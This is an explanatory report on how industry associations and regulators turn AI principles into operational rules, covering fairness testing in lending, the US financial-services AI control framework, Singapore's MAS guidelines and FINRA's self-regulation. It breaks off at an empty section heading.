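# Industry associations and the making of operational rules for AI

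## What industry associations are and why principles need them

An industry association is an organization that firms in one line of business set up, fund and run together. Many only lobby and hold conferences. Others also write rules, such as codes, standards and checklists, that their members and sometimes a whole industry follow. Bankers, insurers and stockbrokers have had such associations for generations, and the leading AI developers founded theirs in 2023.

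Governments and international organizations have repeatedly said that AI should be fair, safe and accountable. Each of these is a principle, meaning a broad aim that leaves open what a firm must do. An operational rule is specific enough that an outsider can check whether a firm met it. Someone has to turn principles into operational rules, and industry bodies often do this.

### What it takes to make a loan model fair

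Suppose a US regulator tells a bank that the model it uses to approve loans must be fair. The bank cannot comply yet, and no inspector could identify a violation, because the requirement does not specify what counts as unfair, how to measure unfairness, how much is too much, who is responsible for the result, or what records the bank must keep.

In the narrow sense, a lender discriminates when it treats an applicant worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. In the wider sense, which US lawyers call disparate impact, even a seemingly neutral policy with no such intent can discriminate if it excludes one group far more than another without a good business reason. From 1977 the federal regulation on equal credit contained an "effects test" for the wider sense, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, recounts in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.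 The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in its final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since July 21. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, thought it unclear whether the courts would accept the change. Consumer Reports still requires firms to test outcomes under its own standard, and notes that disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and various state laws. The same bank may therefore have to meet a narrower definition of fairness for its car loans than for its mortgages.

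Measures of fairness conflict too, and a little arithmetic shows why. Take two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A, 800 would repay and 200 would default; in group B, 600 would repay and 400 would default. The bank's model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default, in both groups alike. On a measure called equalized odds, which compares these percentages between groups, the model is perfectly fair. But it approves 740 people in group A and 580 in group B, a gap of 16 percentage points, so it does badly on demographic parity, which compares overall approval rates. Whenever the model treats repayers alike in both groups, and defaulters alike too, the gap in approvals equals

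(share of repayers approved − share of defaulters approved) × (difference between the groups' repayment rates),

which here is (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.16. To bring the gap down to 5 points on those terms, the first bracket would have to shrink from 0.8 to 0.25, and a model like that can barely tell a good borrower from a bad one.

Someone must then set a threshold. *Verification & Testing*, an unofficial control library, sets it at ±5% for both measures. If that means percentage points, the bank above cannot pass both tests without making its model much less accurate. Even if it approves 5 points more of group B's repayers and 5 points more of its defaulters, the gap only narrows to 11 points. The choice of which test counts therefore determines who is harmed by the model's mistakes.

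Long experience has not settled these questions. US lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for nearly 50 years and have used algorithms for most of that time, which probably makes their compliance programs the longest-running practice of algorithmic fairness, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026). Yet the legal definition changed again this year. In France, the financial supervisor, the ACPR (2026), published a discussion paper on fairness that offers firms reference points for choosing metrics, thresholds and ways of correcting bias. It adds that nobody can entirely standardize these choices, because they depend on context, data and aim.

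### From principle to evidence

Between the word "fair" and something an inspector can hold lie five levels:

1. Principle. AI systems should be fair. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes fairness in its short list of principles for trustworthy AI.

2. Standard. An organization should choose suitable methods and metrics for its AI risks, start with the most significant ones, and write down which risks it cannot or will not measure. That is the gist of NIST's *Measure*, part of the agency's voluntary guidance. The bank now has to pick a measure, but the choice is still its own.

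3. Control objective. This is one checkable outcome that the bank's internal procedures must achieve. For the loan model it might be that the bank compares decisions across protected groups before launch and every quarter afterwards.

4. Procedure. These are the bank's own instructions: which data to use, which measure, what threshold, who runs the test, what happens after a failure. The ±5% test belongs here.

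5. Evidence. This is what remains in the file. The checklist in *Verification & Testing* includes definitions of the protected classes, the exported test results, a report on the metrics and a plan for fixing any problem. A named "control owner" then attests to the work.

Governments tend to write the first two levels and firms the last two, so the control objectives naturally fall to industry bodies. In US finance, the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, has published 230 of them. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), written by consultants who contributed to the list and sell help with using it, shows how each objective is tied to a line in NIST's framework. Each objective also comes with five sample controls and four examples of evidence, so seven principles have become 230 objectives and about 1,150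 sample controls. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, stresses that many of the controls come with an assigned owner and evidence that should hold up in an audit.

More detail does not always bring more precision. Under objective GV-1.1.1, an organization "identifies, monitors, and integrates" the laws and contracts that bear on its AI. An outsider can check that a bank keeps an updated list of laws, but will struggle to say whether the bank integrated them well. A complete file also proves only that the bank ran its test. If the bank chose a poor measure when it wrote the procedure, it can make unfair loans even with perfect paperwork.

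### Who has to join, and who can punish

Two questions sort the bodies that write such documents.

| Type of body | Must firms join? | Can it punish them? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | No | No, beyond expelling a member | A national bankers' association |
| Standards consortium | No | No | Cyber Risk Institute |
| Frontier-developer forum | No | No | Frontier Model Forum |
| Self-regulatory organization (SRO) | Yes, in order to do business | Yes, with fines, suspensions and bans | FINRA |

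A trade association represents the firms of one industry, usually to government, and may also write codes. A standards consortium exists to produce documents, and its members may include associations. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit in which a few direct competitors work out common safety practices for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. None of these bodies can compel anyone by law. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* notes that no financial firm has to adopt the 230 control objectives it describes.

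Like a trade association, a self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, but it writes and enforces rules under powers that a government gives it and supervises. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US securities brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. A broker can resign from its trade association over a disagreement, but it can lose its business if it defies FINRA.

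### The body in the middle

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party to the usual picture of regulation, in which one party makes the rules and another obeys them. In its model, a regulator (R) wants to change what a target (T) does and works through an intermediary (I), which may interpret the rule, adapt it to particular firms, give advice, monitor behavior and sometimes enforce the rule. In the loan example, R is the financial regulator, T is the bank and I is the Cyber Risk Institute. Banks also tell the intermediary which requirements do not work, the intermediary passes on what it sees fit, and the regulator revises the rule.

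Regulators bring in intermediaries to provide capacity for work in the field, expertise, independence or legitimacy that they may lack themselves. Abbott and Levi-Faur expect this to happen more where rules are broad or ambiguous, or apply to very different kinds of firm. AI principles fit that description closely. An industry association can supply expertise and access to firms, but its independence is doubtful because its members are the firms being regulated. It may still develop interests apart from those of any single member. For example, it might want to restrain a reckless firm that could bring about stricter law for everyone. But firms also set up friendly intermediaries as a route to capture, which means steering rules away from the public interest and towards their own.

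The three roles can also overlap. FINRA is a regulator from a broker's point of view but closer to an intermediary from the SEC's. In a companion article, *Enriching the RIT Framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) stress that it matters who selects an intermediary and how. This bears directly on associations, because the firms usually select the intermediary themselves.

### Why governments need associations and distrust them

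The main reason to involve industry associations in making rules for AI is their members' knowledge. Most of the relevant expertise on frontier AI sits inside the companies, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules*, and the companies also hold proprietary information about what their models can do and how well their safety measures work. An association gives competitors a place to compare practices they would not publish. It can also revise a document without waiting for a legislature, but this advantage in speed is less certain than the advantage in expertise. Schuett and colleagues note that voluntary standards can also move slowly when many parties have to agree. A small forum of similar firms may well be faster, partly because the people most likely to object are not members.

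The same features explain the distrust of industry associations. Their experts draw salaries from the firms that the rules will bind. Because confidential practices stay unpublished, an outsider who reads the finished document cannot tell which stricter options the drafters knew about and dropped. Schuett and colleagues would leave more of the drafting with the regulator where industry dominates a standards body and mainly wants lower compliance costs. They think a regulator may rightly hesitate to delegate if the process is opaque and the regulator cannot take the task back. As a safeguard, the regulator can keep the power to decide whether following a private standard counts as obeying the law.

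### How much detail to write for frontier AI

Whoever writes the requirements also has to decide how specific to make them. Schuett and colleagues illustrate the choice with speed limits. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, and a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. With the rule, drivers know in advance how fast they may go, and a speed camera can check whether they complied. But 70 may be needlessly slow on an empty road and dangerous in fog. For frontier AI, the principle could be that systems should be safe and secure, and the rule could be that developers must test each system for dangerous capabilities before release.

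Principles take a lot of work to enforce, because the regulator has to judge case by case, and they leave firms unsure what counts as compliance. They also shift part of the responsibility onto firms, so it may be hard to tell who was at fault after a failure. Rules are easier to check, but they go out of date, catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. They also encourage box-ticking or outright gaming, as in the Volkswagen diesel scandal. Firms that must follow a prescribed method also have little reason to invent a better one.

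Most requirements fall between these poles, and the right place varies by requirement. To find it, Schuett and colleagues ask how well people understand the risk, whether they know what behavior would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the firms' incentives match the public's. They apply these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. One is a policy in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards it adds when it finds them, and when it would pause. In 2024 they thought the law should require such a policy but leave most of its content open, since experts disagreed widely about which safeguards would suffice. They thought reporting rules could be more specific, because lawmakers could already list the categories of information that developers must disclose about their models.

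Overall, they advise starting with principles, having regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, urgently building up regulators' expertise, and adding rules as good practice emerges. US nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and shifting towards principles from the 1990s. By then it was clear that the rules could not prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, and that they were burdensome.

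Much of this assumes that regulators can judge a developer's safety measures even where they could not have specified them. That is plausible, since checking is often easier than designing, but if regulators cannot do this, a principle leaves the developer to judge its own compliance. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' interests diverge from the public's, but concede that this could favor either principles or rules, since such firms might interpret a principle too loosely or game a rule.

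They would also keep voluntary standards fairly abstract at first. On that view, an association that rushed out hundreds of control objectives for frontier AI would risk locking in the wrong practices. By the same criteria, lending suits more detailed standards, because thousands of lenders need to know what the rules require and have decades of practice to draw on. In 2024, frontier AI had only a handful of developers, all rich enough to tolerate some legal uncertainty, and few safety practices that anyone could confidently write down.

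## How banks' and insurers' associations turn AI principles into lists of controls

The 230 control objectives for US finance come from the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF). The US Department of the Treasury released the framework on February 19, 2026, together with a glossary of AI terms. More than 100 financial firms took part in the work.

Associations that write such lists follow much the same steps. They choose a source text, gather a working group of member firms, split broad aims into checkable outcomes, and decide which outcomes apply to which firms. Then they add examples of evidence, take comments, publish the list, and revise it when the law or the technology changes.

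### Choosing a source text and the people to adapt it

The drafters started from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes as voluntary and meant for all industries. According to KPMG, many organizations believe they already follow it, but gaps appear when they apply it to large language models. The drafters also drew on the EU's AI Act, an international standard for managing AI, US guidance on model risk, and Singapore's AI guidelines for financial firms, which were still a consultation draft in February.

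Financial firms already had principles for AI but no agreed account of how to put them into practice. FS-ISAC, a body through which firms share information about cyber threats, had published *Responsible AI Principles* (2024), which covered security, explainability, privacy, fairness, reliability and accountability.

According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, two groups ran the project. One is the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry-led non-profit with more than 70 member organizations, including JPMorganChase, Mastercard and the American Council of Life Insurers. Its chair works for the bank PNC and its vice chair for the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association. The other group is made up of 18 federal and state regulatory organizations, including the Federal Reserve Board, and is led by a Treasury official. Both groups credited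 the Cyber Risk Institute as a co-author.

So regulators were involved from the start, unlike in a purely private code. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* mentions consumer protection as an aim, but neither that announcement nor KPMG's account names a consumer organization among the participants or describes a public comment period. Borrowers and banks may well disagree about which fairness test a loan model should pass, and a working group of banks is unlikely to raise the borrowers' side unprompted.

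KPMG says the framework rests on "broad industry consensus". The firms ranged from credit unions to multinational banks, so wording they could all accept probably had to be fairly general. The objectives repeatedly use verbs such as "identifies" and "establishes processes for", which fit that explanation but are also standard in this kind of document.

### From one NIST outcome to a bank's files

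NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the context and possible harms of a system, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what an organization does about the risks it finds. Each function has categories, and each category has subcategories that state an outcome. The Cyber Risk Institute describes its contribution as a fourth tier, below the subcategories, in its *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation.

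Most subcategories have three to five control objectives. Govern has 81, Map 47, Measure 59 and Manage 43. More than a third of the list concerns how a firm organizes itself, and about a quarter how it measures its AI systems.

Privacy shows how the tiers connect. One of NIST's principles is that trustworthy AI should be "privacy-enhanced". Under Measure 2.10, an organization examines and documents the privacy risk of an AI system. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) summarizes two of the control objectives that the drafters placed below that line:

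- Measure 2.10.1: the firm makes an initial examination of privacy risks, documents the results, and sets up ways to manage risks and incidents such as data breaches.
- Measure 2.10.3: the firm has procedures for tracking the consent of the people whose data it holds and for handling their requests about that data.

A separate reference guide, more than 400 pages long according to Lowenstein Sandler, gives 920 examples of evidence. For a chatbot that answers questions about customers' accounts, evidence for the first objective might be a dated privacy assessment, a breach plan and the record of a drill. For the second, it might be a consent log and a sample of answered requests. KPMG warns that the guide's examples may not satisfy a regulator or auditor, and says firms should weigh the value of each piece of evidence against the cost of producing it.

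An inspector could check every item in that file without learning whether the chatbot reveals one customer's data to another. Some actions listed under the same NIST line in myctrl.tools, an unofficial copy, address that harm more directly, such as deliberately attacking the system to see whether it outputs samples of its training data. A bank may choose that test as one of its own controls, but the summary of Measure 2.10.1 doesn't require it.

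Other parts of the list are easier to test in operation. American Banker describes objectives for a bank to keep a central inventory of its AI systems, define who oversees them, and build a way to shut down a system whose performance becomes inconsistent. An inspector can ask the bank to demonstrate the shutdown. The newspaper writes that the framework is "mandating" some of these measures, but the framework is voluntary.

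### How the list grows with a bank's use of AI

No bank has to start with all 230 objectives. A questionnaire places each bank in one of four stages, and each stage adds objectives to those of the previous stage. The stage descriptions below follow KPMG. The numbers of objectives for the two middle stages come from FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026), and the accounting firm Schneider Downs gives the same figures.

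| Stage | How the institution uses AI | Control objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Not in critical functions or business decisions | 21 |
| Minimal | Only for non-critical tasks, without sensitive data or contact with customers | 126 |
| Evolving | AI drives some outcomes, but no critical decisions | 193 |
| Embedded | AI acts autonomously in critical functions and handles sensitive data | 230 |

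The questionnaire covers six topics: business impact, governance, how a bank deploys AI, its use of other companies' AI, its goals, and the sensitivity of its data. The bank starts with the six statements for the Embedded stage and works down, stopping at the first stage where at least one statement applies to it, so a single match at a higher stage gives it a longer list of controls.

A small local bank will usually have a shorter list than a multinational, but only because it tends to use less AI. A small online lender whose model approves loans on its own would probably count as Embedded and face the same 230 objectives as a bank with thousands of compliance staff. The steepest relative increase comes between the first stage and the second, when the list grows sixfold even though AI still does nothing critical. The Cyber Risk Institute told the FSB that scaling requirements to a firm's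 size and uses keeps community institutions from being "crushed by compliance costs" designed for large ones. Its own framework offers real relief to the least automated banks, but much less to a small bank that has begun to experiment with AI.

FTI considers an imaginary mid-sized bank that uses a chatbot to direct customers to the right help desk and gives every employee access to ChatGPT. FTI would class the bank as Evolving, which adds 67 objectives, because the chatbot deals with customers and employees may be pasting loan applications into ChatGPT or using it to draft messages to clients without any record. The bank might call itself Minimal, since neither tool makes important decisions, but on KPMG's description of the stages, the chatbot alone seems to rule that out. Evolving is the cautious choice, though as a consulting firm FTI also stands to gain when banks take on more work.

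The bank probably already has much of what it needs for the chatbot, including criteria for choosing vendors, service agreements, performance monitoring and a plan for incidents. The gaps are larger for ChatGPT, where the relevant objectives include policies on acceptable use and human supervision, rules on how long the bank keeps data, and documentation of risks from outside suppliers.

FTI also points out that a bank must know where it uses AI to answer the questionnaire, but building that inventory is itself part of the list, with six objectives of its own. The bank therefore has to do some of the work before it can learn how much applies to it. The bank also assesses itself, and FTI found no guidance in the framework for borderline cases. Managers at the same bank could honestly disagree about its stage, or misreport it to save the bank a good deal of money.

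### Keeping the list current

The framework and the glossary were the first of six resources that the Treasury planned to release that February. According to Grant Thornton, later ones include material on explaining AI decisions, a labeling scheme for data quality and guidance on AI-enabled fraud. The Cyber Risk Institute offers the framework as a free download.

Revising the list will be harder than publishing it, because it depends on texts that others control. NIST is updating the first version of its AI framework and will then update the accompanying playbook. The finance objectives copy NIST's numbering, so if NIST moves or merges an outcome, the drafters will have to renumber their list or leave it pointing to lines that no longer exist.

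Changes in the law also give drafters a legitimate reason to prefer general wording. The CFPB removed the effects test from its equal-credit regulation in July, when the framework was five months old. An objective that spelled out the old test would have gone out of date, while one to follow "applicable laws" needs no editing after such a change.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will probably require larger changes to the lists of controls. In its comments to the FSB, the Cyber Risk Institute asks who is responsible when an agent acts outside its intended scope, and what happens when agents at different institutions interact. A list that each firm applies to its own systems has no obvious place for interactions between firms' agents.

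### Singapore: the regulator writes the aims and the firms write the manual

Singapore reached a similar level of detail through a longer process, led throughout by its regulator. In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT. Under the main fairness principle, firms should not use AI to systematically disadvantage people or groups unless they can justify the decision. MAS left firms to work out what counted as a justification.

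The Monetary Authority of Singapore convened Veritas, a consortium of financial and technology companies, to turn its AI principles into methods of assessment. The consortium began with fairness in credit scoring and marketing, and later published open-source software that firms could use to test their models. Firms choose the measure and threshold themselves, and the software does the calculation.

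By 2025 MAS wanted broader guidance, which Fintech News Singapore attributes to generative models and increasingly autonomous systems becoming part of firms' everyday operations. MAS based its draft guidelines on a 2024 review of AI use at key banks and on discussions with firms, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Public consultation ran from November 13, 2025, to January 31, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

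On March 20, 2026, while MAS was still reviewing the comments, it published a toolkit from a second industry consortium, MindForge, which brought together 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners. The toolkit contains a detailed handbook and a set of case studies. It covers older forms of AI as well as generative AI and agents, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) notes. MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026) describes it as aligned with the draft guidelines. The case studies came from participating firms, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. On March 24, a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore, a trade association, published its own handbook on safeguards for generative AI.

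MAS issued the final guidelines on October 7, 2026.

| Text | Date | Who drafted it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEAT principles | 2018 | MAS, with industry input | Voluntary |
| Veritas methods and software | 2021–2023 | Consortium convened by MAS | Voluntary |
| MindForge handbook | March 20, 2026 | Consortium of 24 industry partners | Voluntary, published by MAS |
| Generative AI handbook | March 24, 2026 | Association of Banks in Singapore | Voluntary |
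| AI risk guidelines | October 7, 2026 | MAS, after public consultation | Final, applying in phases from 2027 |

The guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: clear accountability for oversight, risk management throughout a system's life, control of risks from other companies' AI, and effort in proportion to the risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate.

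The final version gave firms more time than the 12-month transition MAS had proposed in the draft. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) gives two dates: October 7, 2027, for the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and October 7, 2028, for those on controls over the life of an AI system and the firm's capabilities. The draft listed fairness among the life-cycle controls. If MAS kept it there, firms will have to meet its expectations on fairness by October 2028, ten years after it published the principle.

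MAS also said that respondents to the consultation gave "strong support" to a principles-based approach, which is unsurprising because it lets them choose their own methods. The draft's grading was similarly loose. Mondaq's guide to it describes comprehensive measures for firms that have integrated AI into their business and basic policies for the rest. Between those two levels, a firm would decide for itself what was proportionate. The US questionnaire is cruder in some ways, but it produces a number that an outsider can compare with the bank's actual use of AI.

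The division of labor in Singapore has a clear advantage over the American one. MAS supervises the firms in the consortium and wrote the expectations that their handbook is meant to help them meet, so it can judge whether the handbook is good enough. But the firms could comment on the draft guidelines and write the handbook for meeting them at almost the same time. The handbook also preceded the final guidelines by more than six months. If MAS later decides that the handbook's methods are too weak, firms will already have built their procedures around them.

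The same order is emerging for AI agents, with industry work coming before any further guidance. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) began developing safeguards for agents with financial firms in July 2026. MAS is due to consult in 2027 on whether the sector needs further guidance on them.

### A code that binds its members, and one that stayed general

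The Dutch Association of Insurers has had an ethical framework for data and AI in force since 2021. It is built around the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group drew up in 2019, which include human oversight, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination. The framework is far shorter and less detailed than the American list, but insurers must follow it to be members of the association, and a separate foundation, the Stichting toetsing verzekeraars, checks whether they do.

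The Dutch insurers' association can require its members to follow its code, whereas the Cyber Risk Institute has no such power over American banks. The association's members account for nearly all of the Dutch insurance market, so the code also applies to firms that would never have adopted it voluntarily. Its weakness is that its requirements are broad. When the foundation checks whether an insurer avoids unfair discrimination, it has to decide what that means for a particular pricing model, and the insurer can dispute its interpretation. A firm can also leave the association, although that would be awkward to explain to customers.

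The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, never turned its AI principles into a list of controls. The principles, published in 2022, concern the use of AI to detect money laundering and other financial crime. Under them, banks should use AI for a legitimate purpose and in proportion to the risk, have the necessary expertise, remain accountable, and be open about their use of it. There are reasons to keep the principles this general, since the group's members answer to supervisors in dozens of countries, and a published list of precise detection thresholds would help the criminals the banks are trying to catch. But two banks could both endorse the principles and run very different systems, and an outsider could not tell from the text which one was falling short.

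### What gets lost on the way down

The most common complaint about such lists is that they turn "be fair" into "document your fairness test". In the American case, NIST made that change before the bankers did. Its fairness outcome, Measure 2.11, is that an organization evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. A lender whose model approves one group at a rate 16 percentage points higher than another can meet that outcome by measuring the gap and recording it.

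Under the Manage function of NIST's framework, an organization has to decide how to respond to its most serious risks, and someone has to sign the decision. But accepting a risk is one of the responses NIST allows, so a bank can find a disparity, record it, accept it and have complete documentation. Only discrimination law or fear of publicity might stop it. The documentation is still useful because a plaintiff or an examiner can use it against the bank, though that may also discourage the bank from testing thoroughly.

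Transparency is changing in a similar way. In its comments to the FSB, the Cyber Risk Institute argued that firms may be unable to show exactly how a complex model reaches a particular decision. It therefore wanted the FSB to emphasize governance, testing, monitoring and documentation as the main ways to meet "transparency objectives". The technical point is sound, and test records can show a supervisor that a model is reliable, but they do little to explain to a customer why the bank turned down her loan. US equal-credit law still requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, so the two meanings of transparency will probably conflict in lending first.

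Splitting principles into separate entries also hides conflicts between them. NIST wants organizations to balance the qualities of trustworthy AI in context, with advice from a broad set of interested parties, whereas the finance framework gives each objective one primary principle. To protect privacy, a bank has reason to collect less information about its customers' race, but it needs that information, or a good estimate of it, to test for fairness. The bank can complete its privacy and fairness entries in different departments without anyone having to settle the conflict.

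Some risks are shared across firms. If hundreds of banks rely on the same few AI models, a fault in one model could affect all of them at once, even if every bank has completed its list of controls. The Cyber Risk Institute raised this danger with the FSB and conceded that individual institutions' practices "may not fully address" it.

### How many firms use the lists

No published figures appear to exist on how many institutions have adopted the FS AI RMF, how many of its objectives they meet, or how many have let an outsider check. The most likely users are the roughly 100 institutions that helped write it, but the United States has more than 8,000 banks and credit unions. For the MindForge handbook, too, only the number of participants is public, not the number of users. In the Netherlands, association membership shows which insurers the code covers, but not how well they follow it.

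A count of adopters would not help much, because a bank could truthfully say it had adopted the American framework after completing 21 objectives, or after choosing a stage that was too low. A useful survey would record each firm's stage, who confirmed it, and how many objectives an independent reviewer found to be working. To find out whether the lists make AI decisions fairer, researchers would also need fairness test results from before and after adoption, which banks have little reason to share.

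## How FINRA makes and enforces rules on its members' use of AI

Unlike the Cyber Risk Institute and the Singapore consortia, FINRA can punish firms, but it has written far less about AI than they have. Its main texts on generative AI are a five-page notice from 2024 and a chapter of similar length from December 2025. Both are based on rules that FINRA wrote with human staff, letters and advertisements in mind.

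### The legal basis

Congress passed the Maloney Act on June 25, 1938, adding section 15A to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The section allows an association of brokers and dealers to register with the SEC and makes the association responsible for policing its members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

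The conditions for registration are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. An association must be able to enforce the securities laws and its own rules against its members. It must charge them reasonable fees, divided fairly, and discipline them by a fair procedure. Its rules must aim to prevent fraud and protect investors, and they may not fix commissions or minimum profits, or burden competition more than the law's purposes require. The limits on price-fixing are a precaution, since competitors with legal power to punish one another could easily become a cartel.

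Membership was voluntary at first, but members could agree to charge outside dealers the same prices as the general public, so a dealer that stayed out lost its trade discount. The statute still allows this, but it matters little now because nearly every broker that deals with the public has had to join since 1983. Section 15(b)(8) of the Exchange Act bars a broker from trading in most securities unless it belongs to a registered association, and FINRA is the only such association open to brokers in general.

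### Who pays and who governs

Members pay for their own supervision, at no cost to taxpayers. In its budget summary, FINRA (2026) expected operating revenues of $1,623 million for the year. About $1,089 million would come from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's revenue, its trading volume and the number of its registered staff. Another $420 million would come from charges for services such as registration and qualification exams, and $114 million from contracts, mostly to supervise trading for stock exchanges.

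According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, the organization budgets on the assumption that it will impose no fines, keeps any fine money in a separate account and does not base anyone's pay on it. The board can spend fines only on a few purposes, including technology and investor education. In 2025 the eligible spending included $6.4 million for data analytics and for building generative AI into FINRA's own work. These arrangements remove the incentive to fine firms for revenue, but FINRA still earns more when its members do well.

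FINRA has recently earned more than it needs, and it returned $50 million to member firms in 2025 and another $100 million in March 2026. During 2025 its staff fell from about 4,200 to about 3,700, largely through voluntary buyouts. FINRA says the cuts reflect greater efficiency, helped by technology. That may be right, but FINRA will have to show that its examinations have not suffered.

FINRA says its board has 23 seats: 12 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. The statute requires only that an association have one or more directors who represent issuers and investors. The public majority comes from a by-law, printed in FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, and the practice dates from reforms that followed NASD's failures in the 1990s. To drop the by-law, FINRA would have to file the change with the SEC.

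A public governor may have no material business relationship with a broker, but may have had one in the past. The twelve current public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, as well as former regulators and the general counsel of a Texas pension fund. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. The board appoints the other industry governors and all the public ones from candidates its own nominating committee proposes. Investors therefore elect none of the public governors, who nominally give them a majority on the board.

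### How a proposal becomes a rule

FINRA's staff usually publish an idea for a rule and ask members, investors and others to comment. If the board approves a proposal, FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments again. Under the U.S. Code (2010), no change takes effect unless the SEC approves it or the statute makes an exception. If the SEC has doubts, it must tell FINRA the possible grounds for rejection and offer a hearing, which must finish within 180 days after the filing is published. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §78s*, the exceptions cover some interpretations, fees and internal matters, which can take effect on filing. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend them.

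A recent proposal on brokers' outside jobs illustrates how long FINRA's rulemaking can take. Early in 2025 FINRA asked for comments on a simpler rule and received more than 200. The board approved a revised version in July. In December, when FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) came out, the staff were still preparing the filing for the SEC. The proposal was meant to reduce burdens on firms, so it probably met less resistance than a demanding rule on AI would. At this pace, a rule that named particular AI techniques could be out of date before it took effect.

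### Examinations, hearings and appeals

FINRA carried out 970 risk-based examinations of member firms in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It has about 3,200 members, so at least about 70% of them had no such examination that year. It also worked on more than 6,500 investigations and "cause" examinations, which follow a particular event such as a complaint or tip.

When examiners find a problem, they can resolve it informally or refer it to FINRA's enforcement staff. A firm that does not want to contest the findings can sign a letter accepting a penalty. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions December 2025* (2025) includes a typical small case, in which Hoopoe Capital Markets of Boston accepted a censure and a $20,000 fine for failing to file the offering documents for five private placements. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

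If the firm contests the charges, a FINRA hearing officer hears the case, normally with two panelists from the industry. The loser can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA body with both industry and outside members. From there a firm or broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court of appeals. Current constitutional challenges to FINRA's powers concern, in part, how much it may do before the SEC has reviewed a case.

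The table below shows the latest figures, most of which come from the annual report. The budget comes from the 2026 summary, and the number of registered representatives (people licensed to sell securities for a member firm) comes from the industry snapshot of FINRA (2026).

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Member firms | About 3,200 |
| Registered representatives, 2025 | 639,723 |
| Staff, end of 2025 | About 3,700 |
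| Budgeted operating expenses, 2026 | $1,224 million |
| Fines, 2025 | $77.6 million, including $3.4 million of surrendered profits |
| Restitution to customers, 2025 | $17.1 million |
| Firms expelled, 2025 | 1 |
| Firms suspended, 2025 | 4 |
| Individuals barred, 2025 | 187 |
| Individuals suspended, 2025 | 235 |

FINRA rarely expels a member firm. Its *Key Statistics* lists between one and seven expulsions a year from 2020 to 2024. FINRA bars individuals far more often, and bars probably affect behavior inside firms more than expulsions do, because a compliance officer or salesperson could lose their career.

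The number of FINRA disciplinary actions has been falling, from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in ThinkAdvisor (2026). Fines rose, but only because of a $26 million fine against Robinhood. Without it, they would have fallen by 15%, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Brian Rubin, one of the analysts, attributed the decline in cases to a strong stock market, a shrinking number of brokers, and FINRA's willingness to resolve problems without formal enforcement. The case totals alone therefore don't show whether members behaved better or FINRA became more lenient.

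Firms also disagree with FINRA about how much of its enforcement falls on small brokers. Another law firm, CSG Law, found a similar fall in the total but argued that small brokers still face a large share of cases. FINRA told InvestmentNews that formal actions against small firms had risen far less between 2020 and 2025 than the critics claimed.

### How the old rules reach AI

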